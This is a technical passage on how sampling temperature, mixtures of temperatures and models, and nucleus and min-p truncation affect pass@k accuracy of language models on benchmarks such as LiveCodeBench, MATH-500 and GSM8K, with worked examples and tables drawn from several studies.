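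Under this condition, moving weight towards hard tasks can only raise the weighted average of m. So if a slightly higher temperature does not lower pass@10, it does not lower pass@100 either. Suppose also that each curve of pass@k against temperature has a single peak. At the best temperature for ten attempts, the pass@10 curve is level, so the pass@100 curve is level or still rising and peaks at the same temperature or a higher one. The best temperature therefore never falls as k grows.

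Neither requirement follows from the definition of pass@k, and Jeong proposes testing both on real tasks. The single peak is easier to accept, since Du and colleagues found it for accuracy over several attempts. The condition on proportional changes is less certain. It requires losses to shrink steadily from easy to hard tasks, but the medium group lost the most in both datasets that Slocum and colleagues used. On GSM8K, going from T = 1 to T = 1.1 lowered one-attempt success by 23 percent in the easy group, 32 percent in the medium group and 13 percent in the hard group. On MATH, the harder dataset, the losses were 25, 32 and 1 percent. These are averages over broad groups for a sizeable step in temperature, so they don't establish how losses compare between individual tasks. They are consistent with T = 1 remaining best for the medium group even with 128 attempts. The best temperature could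 still rise if the condition failed, because the theorem only gives conditions that guarantee a rise.

### A worked example with two groups

Jeong's first numerical example has two equally large groups of tasks. Let t run from 0 at the coolest setting under consideration to 1 at the hottest. The coolest setting is not T = 0, where each success rate would have to be 0 or 1. The success rates are

easy: p = 0.60 − 0.30t  hard: p = 0.25 + 0.15t

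Heating costs the easy group twice as much as it gives the hard group. With a single attempt the mean success rate is 0.425 − 0.075t, which is highest at t = 0. With k attempts, the average chance of total failure is

½ × (0.40 + 0.30t)^k + ½ × (0.75 − 0.15t)^k

The minimum is where the easy group's growing failures exactly offset the hard group's shrinking ones. For k = 3 this means

0.30 × (0.40 + 0.30t)² = 0.15 × (0.75 − 0.15t)²

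Dividing by 0.15 and taking square roots gives 1.414 × (0.40 + 0.30t) = 0.75 − 0.15t, so t is about 0.32. For any larger k, the same steps lead to

t = (0.75 − 0.40r) / (0.15 + 0.30r), where r = 2^(1/(k − 1))

For k = 2 the formula gives a value slightly below zero, so the best available setting is still t = 0.

| Attempts (k) | Best t | Easy success rate there | Hard success rate there | pass@k at t = 0 (%) | pass@k at best t (%) |
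|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 63.9 | 63.9 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 75.7 | 76.6 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 87.6 | 90.5 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 97.2 | 99.0 |

As k grows, the best t approaches 7/9, or about 0.78, where both groups have a success rate of 0.37. At the best t, the hard group's weight must be twice the easy group's to make up for its smaller response to temperature. With three attempts, this means the hard group's failure rate must be 1.41 times the easy group's. With many attempts, a tiny difference in failure rates is enough to double the weight, so the two rates are almost equal.

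Choosing the right temperature improves results by at most about three percentage points in the table. Setting t = 0.67 raises pass@10 from 97.2 to 99.0 percent but lowers pass@1 from 42.5 to 37.5 percent.

### An example in which the best temperature falls

In the second example, one fifth of the tasks do worse with heat and four fifths do better:

minority: p = 0.70 − 0.60t  majority: p = 0.20 + 0.60t

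The mean success rate is now 0.30 + 0.36t, so a single attempt does best at the hottest setting, t = 1. The best t falls to 0.97 for two attempts, 0.72 for three and 0.49 for ten, and approaches 5/12, or about 0.42, as the number of attempts grows.

The best temperature falls because the harder group at t = 0 becomes the easier one at t = 1. The minority has the higher success rate at t = 0, but at t = 1 its rate is 0.1 and the majority's is 0.8. Extra attempts still give more weight to the tasks that the model usually fails, but at t = 1 those are the minority tasks, which benefit from a lower temperature. Pass@10 is 93.0 percent at t = 1, compared with 99.8 percent at t = 0.49. The theorem's condition fails above t = 5/12, where raising the temperature lowers the success rate on the harder tasks and raises it on the easier ones.

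How hard a task is therefore depends on the temperature. In both examples, the best temperature for a single attempt is the one with the highest average success rate. As the number of attempts grows, the best temperature moves towards the one that maximizes the lowest success rate of any task, so it rises or falls depending on where it starts. It would plausibly fall on a benchmark where most tasks need a high temperature but a few have correct answers that a high temperature easily disrupts.

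### When heating helps one task

Jeong also gives a formula for whether heating raises the success rate on a particular task. It is simplest if temperature acts on whole outputs at once. Each complete output then has a score s, and its probability is proportional to exp(s/T). The proportional change in the success rate is

m = (average score of all outputs − average score of correct outputs) / T²

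Raising the temperature helps when correct outputs score lower on average than the model's outputs overall, and hurts when they score higher. Both averages are weighted by the model's own probabilities at temperature T.

Suppose the scores 2, 1 and 0 from the background section now belong to three complete outputs. If the correct output has score 2, it is above average at every temperature, so its probability falls as the temperature rises, from 0.87 at T = 0.5 to 0.51 at T = 2. Now suppose the correct output has score 1. The average score at T = 1 is 1.58, so raising the temperature makes the correct output more likely. Its probability rises from 0.12 at T = 0.5 to 0.31 at T = 2.

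With only three outputs, that probability would keep rising towards one third. But a language model can also produce an enormous number of nonsensical outputs, which we can represent by adding a thousand wrong outputs with a score of −10. They change almost nothing at T = 0.5, but at higher temperatures they take up more of the probability and pull the average score down. At about T = 1.26, the average falls to 1, the score of the correct output, and the success rate peaks at 0.26. By T = 2, the success rate has dropped to 0.14. It therefore follows the common pattern of starting at zero, rising to a single peak and then falling.

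The theorem's condition then roughly requires correct outputs to lie further below the average on hard tasks than on easy ones. This is plausible, since a task is often hard because the model gives some other answer a higher probability. Jeong presents this as one way the condition could arise and does not claim that real models always satisfy it.

Real systems apply temperature token by token, and the formula has a counterpart for this case. It subtracts the chosen token's score from the average score of the possible next tokens at each position, adds up these differences over the output, and averages the sums over correct outputs. Raising the temperature helps if the result is positive. Token-by-token temperature can change which complete answer is most likely, whereas whole-output temperature never does. Suppose an answer can begin with A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4.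 After A, the most likely continuation has probability 0.4 and two others have 0.3 each. After B, one continuation has probability 0.9 and another has 0.1. At T = 1, the most likely complete answer begins with B and has probability 0.36, compared with 0.24 for the best one beginning with A. At T = 0.5, token-by-token sampling lowers the B answer's probability to 0.30 and raises the A answer's to 0.33.

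Slocum and colleagues developed a training method, Soft Preference Learning, that approximates whole-output temperature. On the hard GSM8K problems with 128 attempts, it solved 58.3 percent at a whole-output temperature of 1.1, while ordinary temperature solved 54.1 percent at the same value. At 1.2, the figures were 43.1 and 21.7 percent. Part of the harm from raising the temperature therefore seems to come from applying it one token at a time. The compared models were trained separately, so training differences could also contribute.

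They also plotted the best whole-output temperature for each problem against its difficulty and found an upward trend. The evidence is weak for the hardest problems. A success rate of 1 percent gives about one success in 128 attempts, so a temperature may look best only by chance.

### A toy model with a power law

The theorem doesn't show how fast the best temperature rises, but we can calculate this in a toy model. The toy model replaces the language model with a bell curve over the whole numbers, so each attempt is a random whole number g with probability proportional to exp(−g²/2T). Each task has one correct number, c, and an attempt succeeds if g = c. The farther c is from zero, the harder the task.

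The temperature T is the variance of the bell curve. For a single task, the success rate is highest when T is about c². With c = 10, the best temperature is about 100, where the success rate is only 0.024. These temperatures are not on the same scale as those used for language models. The score of an output is −g²/2, so the formula for whole-output temperature applies, and raising the temperature helps on a task as long as c² exceeds the average of g². The difference between c² and this average is larger for harder tasks, so the condition in Jeong's theorem holds at every temperature.

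The best temperature also depends on how c is distributed over the benchmark. If c follows a normal distribution, the best temperature for pass@k grows approximately as k^0.73, so doubling the attempts multiplies it by about 1.7. If c follows an exponential distribution, in which very hard tasks are more common, the exponent is 1.05 and doubling the attempts slightly more than doubles the best temperature. Both exponents come from fits to the range where pass@k is between 3 and 98 percent. With a power-law distribution, which has even more extremely hard tasks, the regular pattern appears only from about 20 attempts.

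At large k, the best temperature depends on the tail of the difficulty distribution, meaning how quickly tasks become rarer as they get harder. Two benchmarks with the same mean and variance of difficulty can therefore need quite different temperatures. If the tail is thin, a moderate number of attempts solves nearly every task, and few unsolved tasks remain to raise the best temperature. If the tail is fat, each increase in k brings another set of harder tasks within reach, so the best temperature keeps rising. On any finite benchmark, it eventually stops rising at the temperature that suits the hardest task.

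The toy model leaves out most of what limits temperature in practice. Its tasks all share the same bell curve, whereas a language model has a different distribution for each prompt. Each task has one correct output, and temperature acts on whole outputs, so one bad token can't spoil the rest of an answer. The best temperature is also always higher for harder tasks, so it can never fall as tasks get harder.

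### Best temperatures measured up to 1,024 attempts

Orly and colleagues used their measured temperature profiles to calculate the best single temperature for different numbers of attempts. They left out questions that a model almost never solved at any temperature. The benchmarks in the table cover programming (LiveCodeBench), mathematics (MATH-500) and other people's beliefs (Hi-ToM).

| Benchmark | Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 | k = 1,024 |
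|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | GPT OSS 20B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-8B | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| MATH-500 | GPT OSS 20B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| MATH-500 | Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
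| MATH-500 | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Hi-ToM | GPT OSS 20B | 1.125 | 1.275 | 1.5 | 1.575 |
| Hi-ToM | Mistral 7B Instruct | 1.425 | 1.575 | 1.8 | 1.875 |
| Hi-ToM | Qwen3-8B | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Hi-ToM | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.575 |

In ten of the twelve rows, the best temperature was higher for 1,024 attempts than for one, and in the other two it was the same. It dipped between one and 1,024 attempts for GPT OSS 20B and Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench, but both dips are too small to count as examples of a falling best temperature. With 16 attempts, GPT OSS 20B solved 79.6 percent of the problems at T = 0.8 and 79.4 percent at T = 0.9.

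The size of the shift in the best temperature doesn't measure how much temperature affects pass rates. Qwen3-8B's best temperature on LiveCodeBench rose from 0.1 for one attempt to 1.2 for sixteen, partly because temperature hardly mattered for a single attempt. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.2 lowered pass@1 only from 58.5 to 57.1 percent, but it raised pass@16 from 67.4 to 79.9 percent.

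On MATH-500, the same model is a partial exception to the idea that harder questions need higher temperatures. Among questions whose best temperature was above 0.1, the average best temperature fell from 1.14 for the easier ones to 0.99 for the harder ones. But the best temperature for the whole benchmark rose slightly with more attempts, from 0.9 to 1.0. The questions excluded from the average, which do best near T = 0, probably lowered the benchmark's best temperature for a single attempt and mattered less as attempts increased.

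All these rises are far slower than in the toy model. Between 16 and 1,024 attempts, an exponent of 0.73 would multiply the best temperature by about 20, but for Mistral 7B Instruct on LiveCodeBench the best temperature rose only from 0.8 to 1.0. At T = 2 the model solved only 4 percent of the problems in 512 attempts, compared with 89 percent at T = 1, so a benchmark with harder problems could not have raised its best temperature much.

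## Spreading attempts over several temperatures

So far, the best temperature has meant the best single temperature for all attempts. An operator could instead make some attempts at a low temperature and others at a high one, which can help when different tasks do best at different temperatures. Two studies disagree about how much this helps.

### Twelve temperatures and four models

In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe tested four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The models made 1,024 attempts at each problem at each of 12 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one attempt at T = 0. A problem counted as solved if any attempt at any temperature succeeded. The table shows the gain in percentage points compared with 1,024 attempts at T = 0.6.

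| Benchmark | Problems | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| MATH-500, hardest level | 134 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 175 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| Hi-ToM | 200 | 11.0 | 18.0 | 9.0 | 2.5 |

Spreading attempts over several temperatures gives a mean gain of 7.3 points. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model solves different problems at different temperatures, so sampling at only one temperature misses some of the problems it can solve. When they compared each problem's success rate at two temperatures, most problems had similar rates at both, and the average success rate barely changed with temperature. The gains came from problems with a few successes at one temperature and none at the other.

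Some of the results depend on very few problems. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the 4B model's gain of 13.3 points is four problems. The largest gain in the table, on Hi-ToM, came from a model that solved 37 percent of the questions at T = 0.6, while a model a third of its size solved 71.5 percent. Wu and colleagues note that weaker models sometimes solve Hi-ToM questions for spurious reasons.

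### How much of the gain comes from extra attempts

The main comparison is between about 12,300 attempts spread over twelve temperatures and 1,024 attempts at one temperature. Suppose a problem has a success rate of 1 in 2,000 at every temperature. A run of 1,024 attempts then solves it with probability 0.40, and twelve such runs solve it with probability 0.998. The problem would also appear solvable at only about five of the twelve temperatures. Wu and colleagues interpret this pattern as different problems being solvable at different temperatures.

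They did run one check with equal budgets, using Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025. With 13,312 attempts per problem at T = 0.7, the model solved no more problems than with 1,024. It solved two more of the 30 problems when a similar number of attempts were spread over the temperatures. The same model had gained four problems over T = 0.6, so it could apparently solve the other two at T = 0.7 alone.

Those two remaining problems are the best evidence in the study that spreading helps, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the model solved them. If the model solved a problem dozens of times at some other temperature, 13,312 failures at T = 0.7 would show a real difference. If it solved the problem only once in the mixture's 12,288 attempts, 13,312 attempts at a single temperature with the same success rate would all fail about a third of the time. The check also used only T = 0.7, which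 may not be the best single temperature for so many attempts. Wu and colleagues found that they needed fewer temperatures to match the full mixture when they started from the high end of the range, because higher temperatures could also produce the solutions found at low ones.

Lucky guesses can inflate a count of rare successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly would be right about 13 times in 13,312 attempts. To exclude lucky guesses, Wu and colleagues had GPT-5 check every correct attempt at AIME problems that a model solved in at most 32 of 1,024 attempts. GPT-5 compared the reasoning with several human-written solutions, and only attempts it judged valid counted. In the equal-budget check, the extra attempts at T = 0.7 produced correct answers to problems that were unsolved after 1,024 attempts, but GPT-5 judged the reasoning behind all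 of those answers invalid. The conclusion that more attempts stop helping therefore depends on an AI grader, which the researchers did not use on the other benchmarks.

Their case study is weaker evidence. The problem asks how many zeros sin(7π sin(5x)) has between 0 and 2π. A sound solution uses the fact that the function is zero whenever sin(5x) is a multiple of 1/7, and counts the solutions for each multiple. Two of 1,024 attempts did this at T = 0.7 and none did at T = 0.9, where typical attempts listed approximate crossing points instead. But if the true success rate at both temperatures were 2 in 1,024, a run of 1,024 attempts would contain no success about 14 percent of the time. With so many problems and temperatures to choose from, such a contrast is easy to find by chance. The difference in reasoning adds little, because successes at one temperature are being compared with failures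 at the other, and 1,022 attempts at T = 0.7 failed too.

Their comparison of the base model Qwen3-4B with the trained model Polaris-4B-Preview has a similar imbalance. The base model matched the trained one when its attempts covered temperatures up to 1.4, but it had 128 attempts at each temperature, while the trained model had 128 in total.

### Agreement across temperatures

Wu and colleagues developed a rule for dropping easy problems early. In each round, the model makes one attempt per temperature, leaving out temperatures from 0.1 to 0.3. It stops working on a problem once the same answer accounts for at least 80 percent of the attempts at every temperature. The rule cut computation by 27 to 46 percent on average, depending on the model, and lost no solved problems in mathematics or programming.

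On Hi-ToM, however, the 1.7B model's score fell from 55 to 42 percent. Leaving out the lowest temperatures could explain part of the loss. The rest must come from questions on which the attempts at every temperature agreed on a wrong answer and the model would have given the right one only later. Changing the temperature did little to stop the attempts from sharing a mistake on those questions.

### The best possible mixture

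Orly and colleagues asked how much an operator could gain by dividing attempts among temperatures in the best way. With about 1,500 attempts per question at each temperature, they could estimate each question's temperature profile and calculate the result of any mixture of temperatures without running it.

The smooth curve fitted to each question's success counts was required to have a single peak, so it can't reveal a second one. The claim that success rates have only one peak across temperatures therefore rests on the raw counts, where the few deviations were mostly small enough to be noise. Because a question's success rate usually declines gradually on either side of its best temperature, the question is less likely to be solvable at temperature 0.7 and impossible at 0.9.

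With the profiles in hand, choosing a mixture becomes an allocation problem. Let pᵢⱼ be the success rate on question i at temperature j, and let Kⱼ be the number of attempts at that temperature. For n questions, the goal is to minimise

average chance of total failure = (1/n) × Σᵢ Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^Kⱼ

while keeping the sum of the Kⱼ equal to the budget K. The product over temperatures is the exponential of Σⱼ Kⱼ ln(1 − pᵢⱼ), which is linear in the allocation. An exponential of a linear function never bends downward, and neither does an average of such functions, so the problem is convex. If the Kⱼ may be fractions, any allocation that no small change can improve is the best of all. Orly and colleagues solved this version first and then searched the whole-number allocations close to the solution.

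They also chose the allocation using all questions but one, scored it on the question left out, and repeated this for every question, to avoid rewarding an allocation for fitting noise. The table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench problems solved by Mistral 7B Instruct, the model in their main illustration. The best single temperature and the best allocation in the table are chosen and scored on the same questions, but leaving questions out changes the allocation's scores by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

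| Temperatures used | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 128 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 only | 18.6 | 38.0 | 55.3 | 66.0 |
| 0.6 only | 17.7 | 45.7 | 70.1 | 83.3 |
| 1.0 only | 14.3 | 46.6 | 73.9 | 89.1 |
| Even spread over 16 temperatures | 16.6 | 41.9 | 67.8 | 83.3 |
| Best single temperature for this budget | 18.6 | 47.5 | 74.4 | 89.1 |
| Best allocation for this budget | 18.6 | 47.5 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

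The last two rows are identical to the precision shown. For this model, mixing temperatures adds almost nothing once the operator chooses a single temperature to suit the number of attempts. The clearest gain from mixing in the LiveCodeBench results is for Qwen3-8B with two attempts, where the best allocation solved 64.8 percent of problems and the best single temperature solved 64.3 percent.

Orly and colleagues say that the best allocation beats each fixed temperature by about 10 percent at some number of attempts. Their detailed results suggest a smaller advantage over a well-chosen temperature. For the Mistral model, T = 0.6 was at most 6.5 percent below the best allocation at any reported budget up to 512 attempts. For each of the other three models, some fixed temperature stayed within about 2 percent of the best allocation. An operator would need data to find these temperatures, but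 would also need data to find the best allocation.

The even spread, which Wu and colleagues recommend, scored 5.6 points lower than the best single temperature at 16 attempts. Part of the gap comes from the temperature range, which here went up to T = 2, where the Mistral model almost never succeeds. Wu and colleagues stopped at 1.2. An even spread still always puts some attempts near a suitable temperature, and Orly and colleagues consider it useful when tuning is impractical.

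### When splitting attempts pays

Orly and colleagues give two reasons why mixing adds so little. One concerns pairs of questions that need different temperatures. Suppose each question has an expert temperature where its success rate is E, and assume that neither question is ever solved at the other's expert temperature. At a compromise temperature between the two, both have success rate C. If the operator splits K attempts equally between the expert temperatures, only half of them are useful for each question:

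splitting: chance of success = 1 − (1 − E)^(K/2)

compromise: chance of success = 1 − (1 − C)^K

When the success rates are small, halving the number of useful attempts has the same effect as halving the success rate. Splitting is therefore better only if each expert temperature has more than twice the success rate of the compromise temperature (E > 2C).

With E = 0.01 and K = 100, splitting solves each question with probability 0.395. A compromise with C = 0.006 does better, at 0.452, and one with C = 0.004 does worse, at 0.330. So splitting unnecessarily lowers the probability by 5.7 percentage points in this example, and failing to split when it would help lowers it by 6.5. Orly and colleagues say that unnecessary splitting does much more harm, but this doesn't follow from their formula.

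The threshold is lower if each question has some chance of success at the other question's expert temperature. For two bell-shaped profiles of equal height and width, splitting the attempts works better when E is more than √e times C (about 1.65 times). At this threshold, the compromise temperature is one standard deviation from each peak, where a bell curve changes from bending downward to bending upward. If the compromise is farther from the peaks, moving half the attempts slightly towards each peak helps, because each question gains more from the attempts that move closer to its peak than it loses from those that move away.

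To see how often real questions meet such a condition, Orly and colleagues defined a question's efficient range as the temperatures at which its success rate is at least half its maximum. Two questions with overlapping ranges can share a temperature without much loss. The ranges narrow slowly and unevenly as questions get harder. On MATH-500, a tenfold increase in difficulty narrowed the range by 0.39 for Qwen3-8B and by 0.05 for the Mistral model, for which difficulty explained 2 percent of the variation.

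They then grouped questions of similar difficulty and, for each group, looked for the temperature that fell within the efficient ranges of the most questions. On Hi-ToM, that temperature suited at least 83 percent of the questions in every group. On MATH-500, the share fell to between a third and two thirds for groups near the hard end, and on LiveCodeBench it fell even lower. Mixing temperatures should therefore be most likely to help on hard programming problems.

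### Why tasks near the budget matter most

The other reason concerns questions of different difficulty. Orly and colleagues define a question's hardness as

H = −1 / ln(1 − p)

which is the number of attempts needed for a 63 percent chance of success. It is roughly 1/p when the success rate p is small. With K attempts, the value of one more is greatest for questions with H = K. For other questions, it is smaller by the factor

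α × e^(1 − α), where α = K/H

With 100 attempts, a question with H = 10 has a factor of 0.001, because the model has almost certainly solved it already. An operator can therefore choose the temperature for questions whose H is close to the number of attempts and mostly ignore easier ones. The efficient temperature ranges of these harder questions tend to overlap, so one temperature suits many of them.

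Harder questions drop out much more slowly. A question with H = 1,000 has a factor of 0.25, and one with H = 10,000 has a factor of 0.03. If a benchmark contains many such questions, together they can influence the best temperature.

Orly and colleagues checked whether a temperature chosen on a whole benchmark also works on its parts. They divided the three benchmarks by labels such as subject, difficulty level and source, and tested budgets from 1 to 1,024 attempts. The benchmark-wide temperature did at least 10 percent worse than the best temperature for each part in only 15 of 2,688 cases, all with four attempts or fewer. It did at least 1 percent worse in an eighth of the cases.

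### The problems that only one study counted

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Orly and colleagues left out questions whose success rate stayed below 0.1 percent at every temperature, because they had too few successes to determine a curve. They also calculated results only up to 1,024 attempts. Wu and colleagues used about 12,000, and their gains came from problems that the models solved very rarely. According to the formula for hardness, the questions that matter most at that number of attempts have success rates of about 1 in 12,000, and the profile data contain none of these.

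Mixing temperatures could help more on such questions, because the efficient temperature ranges for different questions overlap less as questions get harder. Testing this would require tens of thousands of attempts at every temperature, to get several successes per question at each useful one, and a way to exclude lucky guesses. For budgets up to about a thousand attempts, the evidence favours a single temperature tuned to the budget.

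### Mixing models as well as temperatures

Mixing has produced much larger gains in a study that varied more than temperature. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Inference Efficiently with Optimized Sample Compute Allocation*, solved the same allocation problem for whole configurations, each a combination of model, temperature and sometimes programming language or prompt. Their method, OSCA, works in two steps:

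1. Make 50 attempts at each training problem with each configuration to estimate the success rates.
2. Start from a random allocation and keep moving one attempt from one configuration to another as long as this raises the predicted pass rate.

The LiveCodeBench experiment combined three models (GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek), temperatures from 0 to 1.6, and solutions in Python or C++. The allocation of attempts was learned from 305 older problems and tested on 205 newer ones. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

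| Allocation | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single configuration | 48.9 | 53.5 | 57.3 | 70.2 |
| Even spread | 51.4 | 64.4 | 73.3 | 88.9 |
| OSCA | 64.5 | 72.0 | 75.4 | 87.7 |

OSCA solved more problems with four attempts than the best single configuration did with 512, so the paper claims better accuracy with 128 times less computation. At 512 attempts, the even spread was slightly ahead of OSCA. OSCA's advantage over the best single configuration was much smaller on LiveBench, a collection of mathematics, reasoning, language and data-analysis tasks. With eight attempts, OSCA solved 67.0 percent and the best single configuration solved 65.2 percent. With 256, both solved 83.0 percent.

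Zhang and colleagues then tested on LiveBench whether OSCA's gain came from mixing temperatures, mixing models, or both, and found that it came from varying both together. With several temperatures but only one model, OSCA only matched the best single configuration, which agrees with what Orly and colleagues found. With several models but only one temperature, it did worse than the best single configuration, presumably because the models need different temperatures.

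An example from the paper shows why models differ from temperatures in this respect. One configuration solves a first problem 10 percent of the time and a second problem 1 percent of the time, and another configuration has the opposite rates. Ten attempts with either one solve 37.3 percent of the problems on average, while five attempts with each solve 43.8 percent. Ten attempts with a third configuration that solved both problems 6 percent of the time would solve 46.1 percent. There is always a temperature between two others that might serve as this third configuration, but there is no such setting between GPT-4o and Gemini.

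Mixing configurations would be unnecessary if an operator could predict which one suits a problem. For each LiveCodeBench problem, Zhang and colleagues tried to do this by finding the training problems with the most similar text and using the configurations that had worked best on them. At the smallest number of attempts they compared, the best version of this method solved 68.8 percent of the problems, while OSCA's fixed mixture solved 72.0 percent. At the largest, the prediction method solved 86.6 percent and the fixed mixture 86.7 percent.

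## Nucleus and min-p sampling

Besides setting a temperature, many systems truncate the distribution by removing unlikely tokens before each draw, as the 2021 Codex experiment did. Truncation usually improves the average attempt, especially at high temperatures, but it can make some solutions impossible to sample, however many attempts the model makes.

Nucleus sampling, or top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed in 2019, keeps the most likely tokens, adding them in order of probability until their total reaches a chosen threshold, such as 0.9. Min-p sampling, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Turning Up the Heat*, keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most likely token's. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

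The table applies a nucleus total of 0.9 and a min-p fraction of 0.1 to a sharp and a flat distribution over five tokens.

| Token | Sharp | Sharp, nucleus | Sharp, min-p | Flat | Flat, nucleus | Flat, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
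| E | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

In the sharp distribution, token A has a probability below 0.9, so nucleus sampling also keeps B and C. Min-p removes them because both are below its threshold of 0.08. In the flat distribution, the first four tokens reach 0.91, so nucleus sampling drops E. Min-p keeps E because its threshold is only 0.03. Min-p is therefore stricter than nucleus sampling when the model is confident and more lenient when it isn't.

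### Temperature before or after truncation

A system can apply the temperature before it truncates or afterwards. For the sharp distribution at T = 2, the order makes a large difference:

| Rule | Temperature first | Truncation first |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus, 0.9 | All five tokens: 0.50, 0.15, 0.13, 0.11, 0.11 | Three tokens: 0.65, 0.19, 0.16 |
| Min-p, 0.1 | All five tokens: 0.50, 0.15, 0.13, 0.11, 0.11 | Token A only |

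For min-p the effect has a simple formula. Write f for the fraction. If the temperature comes first, a token survives when

P(token) / P(top token) ≥ f^T

where both probabilities are those at T = 1. With f = 0.1, a token has to be a tenth as likely as the top token at T = 1, a hundredth as likely at T = 2 and a thousandth as likely at T = 3. If truncation comes first, the requirement stays at a tenth, and a higher temperature only evens out the probabilities of the survivors.

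Nguyen and colleagues ran two studies in which people rated stories from 1 to 10. They say the first study's software, Hugging Face's Transformers library, applied temperature after truncation, although another passage of the paper describes the opposite order for the same library. For the second study they switched to a system that applied temperature first. For nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 at T = 3, the mean quality rating was 7.11 in the first study and 1.23 in the second. The order can't explain all of this drop, because ratings for sampling without truncation also fell, from about 6.8 to 1.0. The second study also used longer stories and told participants to penalise incoherent ones.

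### Removing the long tail

Truncation is meant to stop the many unlikely tokens from together outweighing the sensible ones at high temperatures. The toy vocabulary of Du and colleagues has ten proper tokens with a score of 0 and 30,000 improper ones with a score of −10. To compare how well each rule works on this vocabulary, the table gives the chance that the next token is improper when temperature is applied before truncation.

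| Temperature | No truncation | Nucleus, 0.9 | Min-p, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 12% | 2% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 79% | 77% | 0 |

At T = 1.5, the proper tokens hold only 21 percent of the probability, so nucleus sampling must include about 26,000 improper ones to reach 90 percent. Min-p includes none until T is about 4.3. Real vocabularies have no such clean gap between proper and improper tokens, so min-p would start to include improper ones at a lower temperature.

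Nguyen and colleagues give a real example in which a model predicts the next word in a sentence saying that a rainbow results from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. The model gave "light" a probability of 98.3 percent at T = 1 and 34.4 percent at T = 3. At T = 3, nucleus sampling raised this only to 38.2 percent, while min-p raised it to 80.9 percent and gave the rest to "sunlight".

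### Solutions that no number of attempts can reach

Truncation lowers the success rate when a correct solution needs one of the removed tokens. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks. On the first, the model's usual approach works, and truncation raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.6 by preventing stray errors. On the second, the only method that works begins with a token that has a probability of 0.02. The top token has a probability of 0.6, and the tokens ranked above the needed one add up to more than 0.9. The model succeeds half the time after drawing the needed token, so its success rate without truncation is 0.01. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 and min-p at 0.1 both remove that token, which reduces the rate to zero.

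| Attempts | pass@k without truncation (%) | pass@k with truncation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 30.0 |
| 3 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| 4 | 48.8 | 48.7 |
| 10 | 54.7 | 50.0 |
| 100 | 81.7 | 50.0 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 50.0 |

Truncation helps for up to three attempts and does harm from then on.

A higher temperature can restore the missing word only if the system applies temperature before truncation. At temperature 1, the word is one thirtieth as likely as the top word, so a min-p fraction of 0.1 removes it until 0.1^T falls to 1/30, at T = 1.48. The task's temperature profile is zero below that temperature and then jumps. If truncation comes first, the profile is zero at every temperature. Real models can often reach the same method through a different word or at a later step, so truncation will more often lower a success rate than reduce it to zero. An operator with a large budget could still make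 some attempts without truncation to guard against the risk.

### Min-p and nucleus sampling on GSM8K

Nguyen and colleagues tested several truncation rules with Mistral 7B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Each prompt included eight worked examples, and the model wrote out its reasoning before each answer. The nucleus total was 0.9, and the min-p fraction was 0.05 or 0.1. They applied temperature before truncation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with a standard error of 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

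| Temperature | No truncation | Nucleus | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 39.4 |
| 0.7 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1 | 17.5 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

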